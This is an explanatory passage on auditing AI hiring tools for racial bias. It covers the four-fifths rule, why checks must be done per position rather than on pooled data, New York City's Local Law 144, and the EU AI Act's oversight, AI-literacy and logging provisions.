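The researchers used the four-fifths rule from US employment practice, which flags a position if the software recommends one group less than 80% as often as the group it recommends most. They found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for positions where the software failed this test for their group.

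When the researchers pooled all the positions, the problem disappeared. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for a warehouse job, and another 100 of each apply for a finance job. The software recommends 60 Black and 45 white applicants for the warehouse job, and 20 Black and 35 white applicants for the finance job. Each group gets 80 recommendations in total, but the software recommends Black applicants for finance only 57% as often as white applicants. An audit should therefore check each position separately, though a position with few applicants can fail by chance. If the software recommends half of all applicants regardless of race, a group of 20 still has about a 13% chance of falling below the four-fifths line.

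Stanford HAI also estimates that 40,000 more applications from Black and Asian candidates would have gone on to the next stage if the software had recommended them at the same rate as applications from the most favoured group. This estimate assumes that employers act on the recommendations. The study did not examine employers' final choices, which could be fairer or less fair than the software's recommendations.

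New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, also focuses on the tool. Employers that use an automated tool to help choose job candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias within the year before they use it. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor compares the rates at which the tool selects people of each sex and each racial or ethnic group, or the rates at which it scores them above the median. The law does not set a threshold that the tool must meet.

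The city's rules allow an auditor to combine data from several employers, which can hide the kind of disparity that the Stanford researchers found. The rules also exclude a tool whose score counts no more than the employer's other criteria, unless the employer uses the score to overrule those criteria. Yet in Gaudeul and colleagues' experiment, an AI's bias affected professionals' choices even though they relied only weakly on the AI. An employer can comply with the law without checking how its recruiters use the recommendations.

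The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with the person using the tool. It classes many systems used in hiring, lending and courts as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, requires developers and users of AI systems in general to take measures to ensure that their staff have enough AI literacy.

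Under the original Act, most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the date for uses such as hiring has reportedly moved to December 2027. The same proposal would have replaced companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments and the Commission to encourage AI literacy. Organisations should check the current consolidated text before relying on either provision.

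Awareness and training are reasonable requirements, but they do not measure how staff use an AI's advice. A company could train all its staff and still not know whether they follow that advice more readily for one group than for another.

The Act's record-keeping rules could help more. High-risk systems must automatically log events, and the organisations using them must generally keep any logs they control for at least six months. But the Act does not explicitly require a record of the user's first judgement, and six months is often too short to learn the outcome. The Dane County researchers followed each case for a year, so a court that deleted its logs after six months could not have repeated even their interim analysis.
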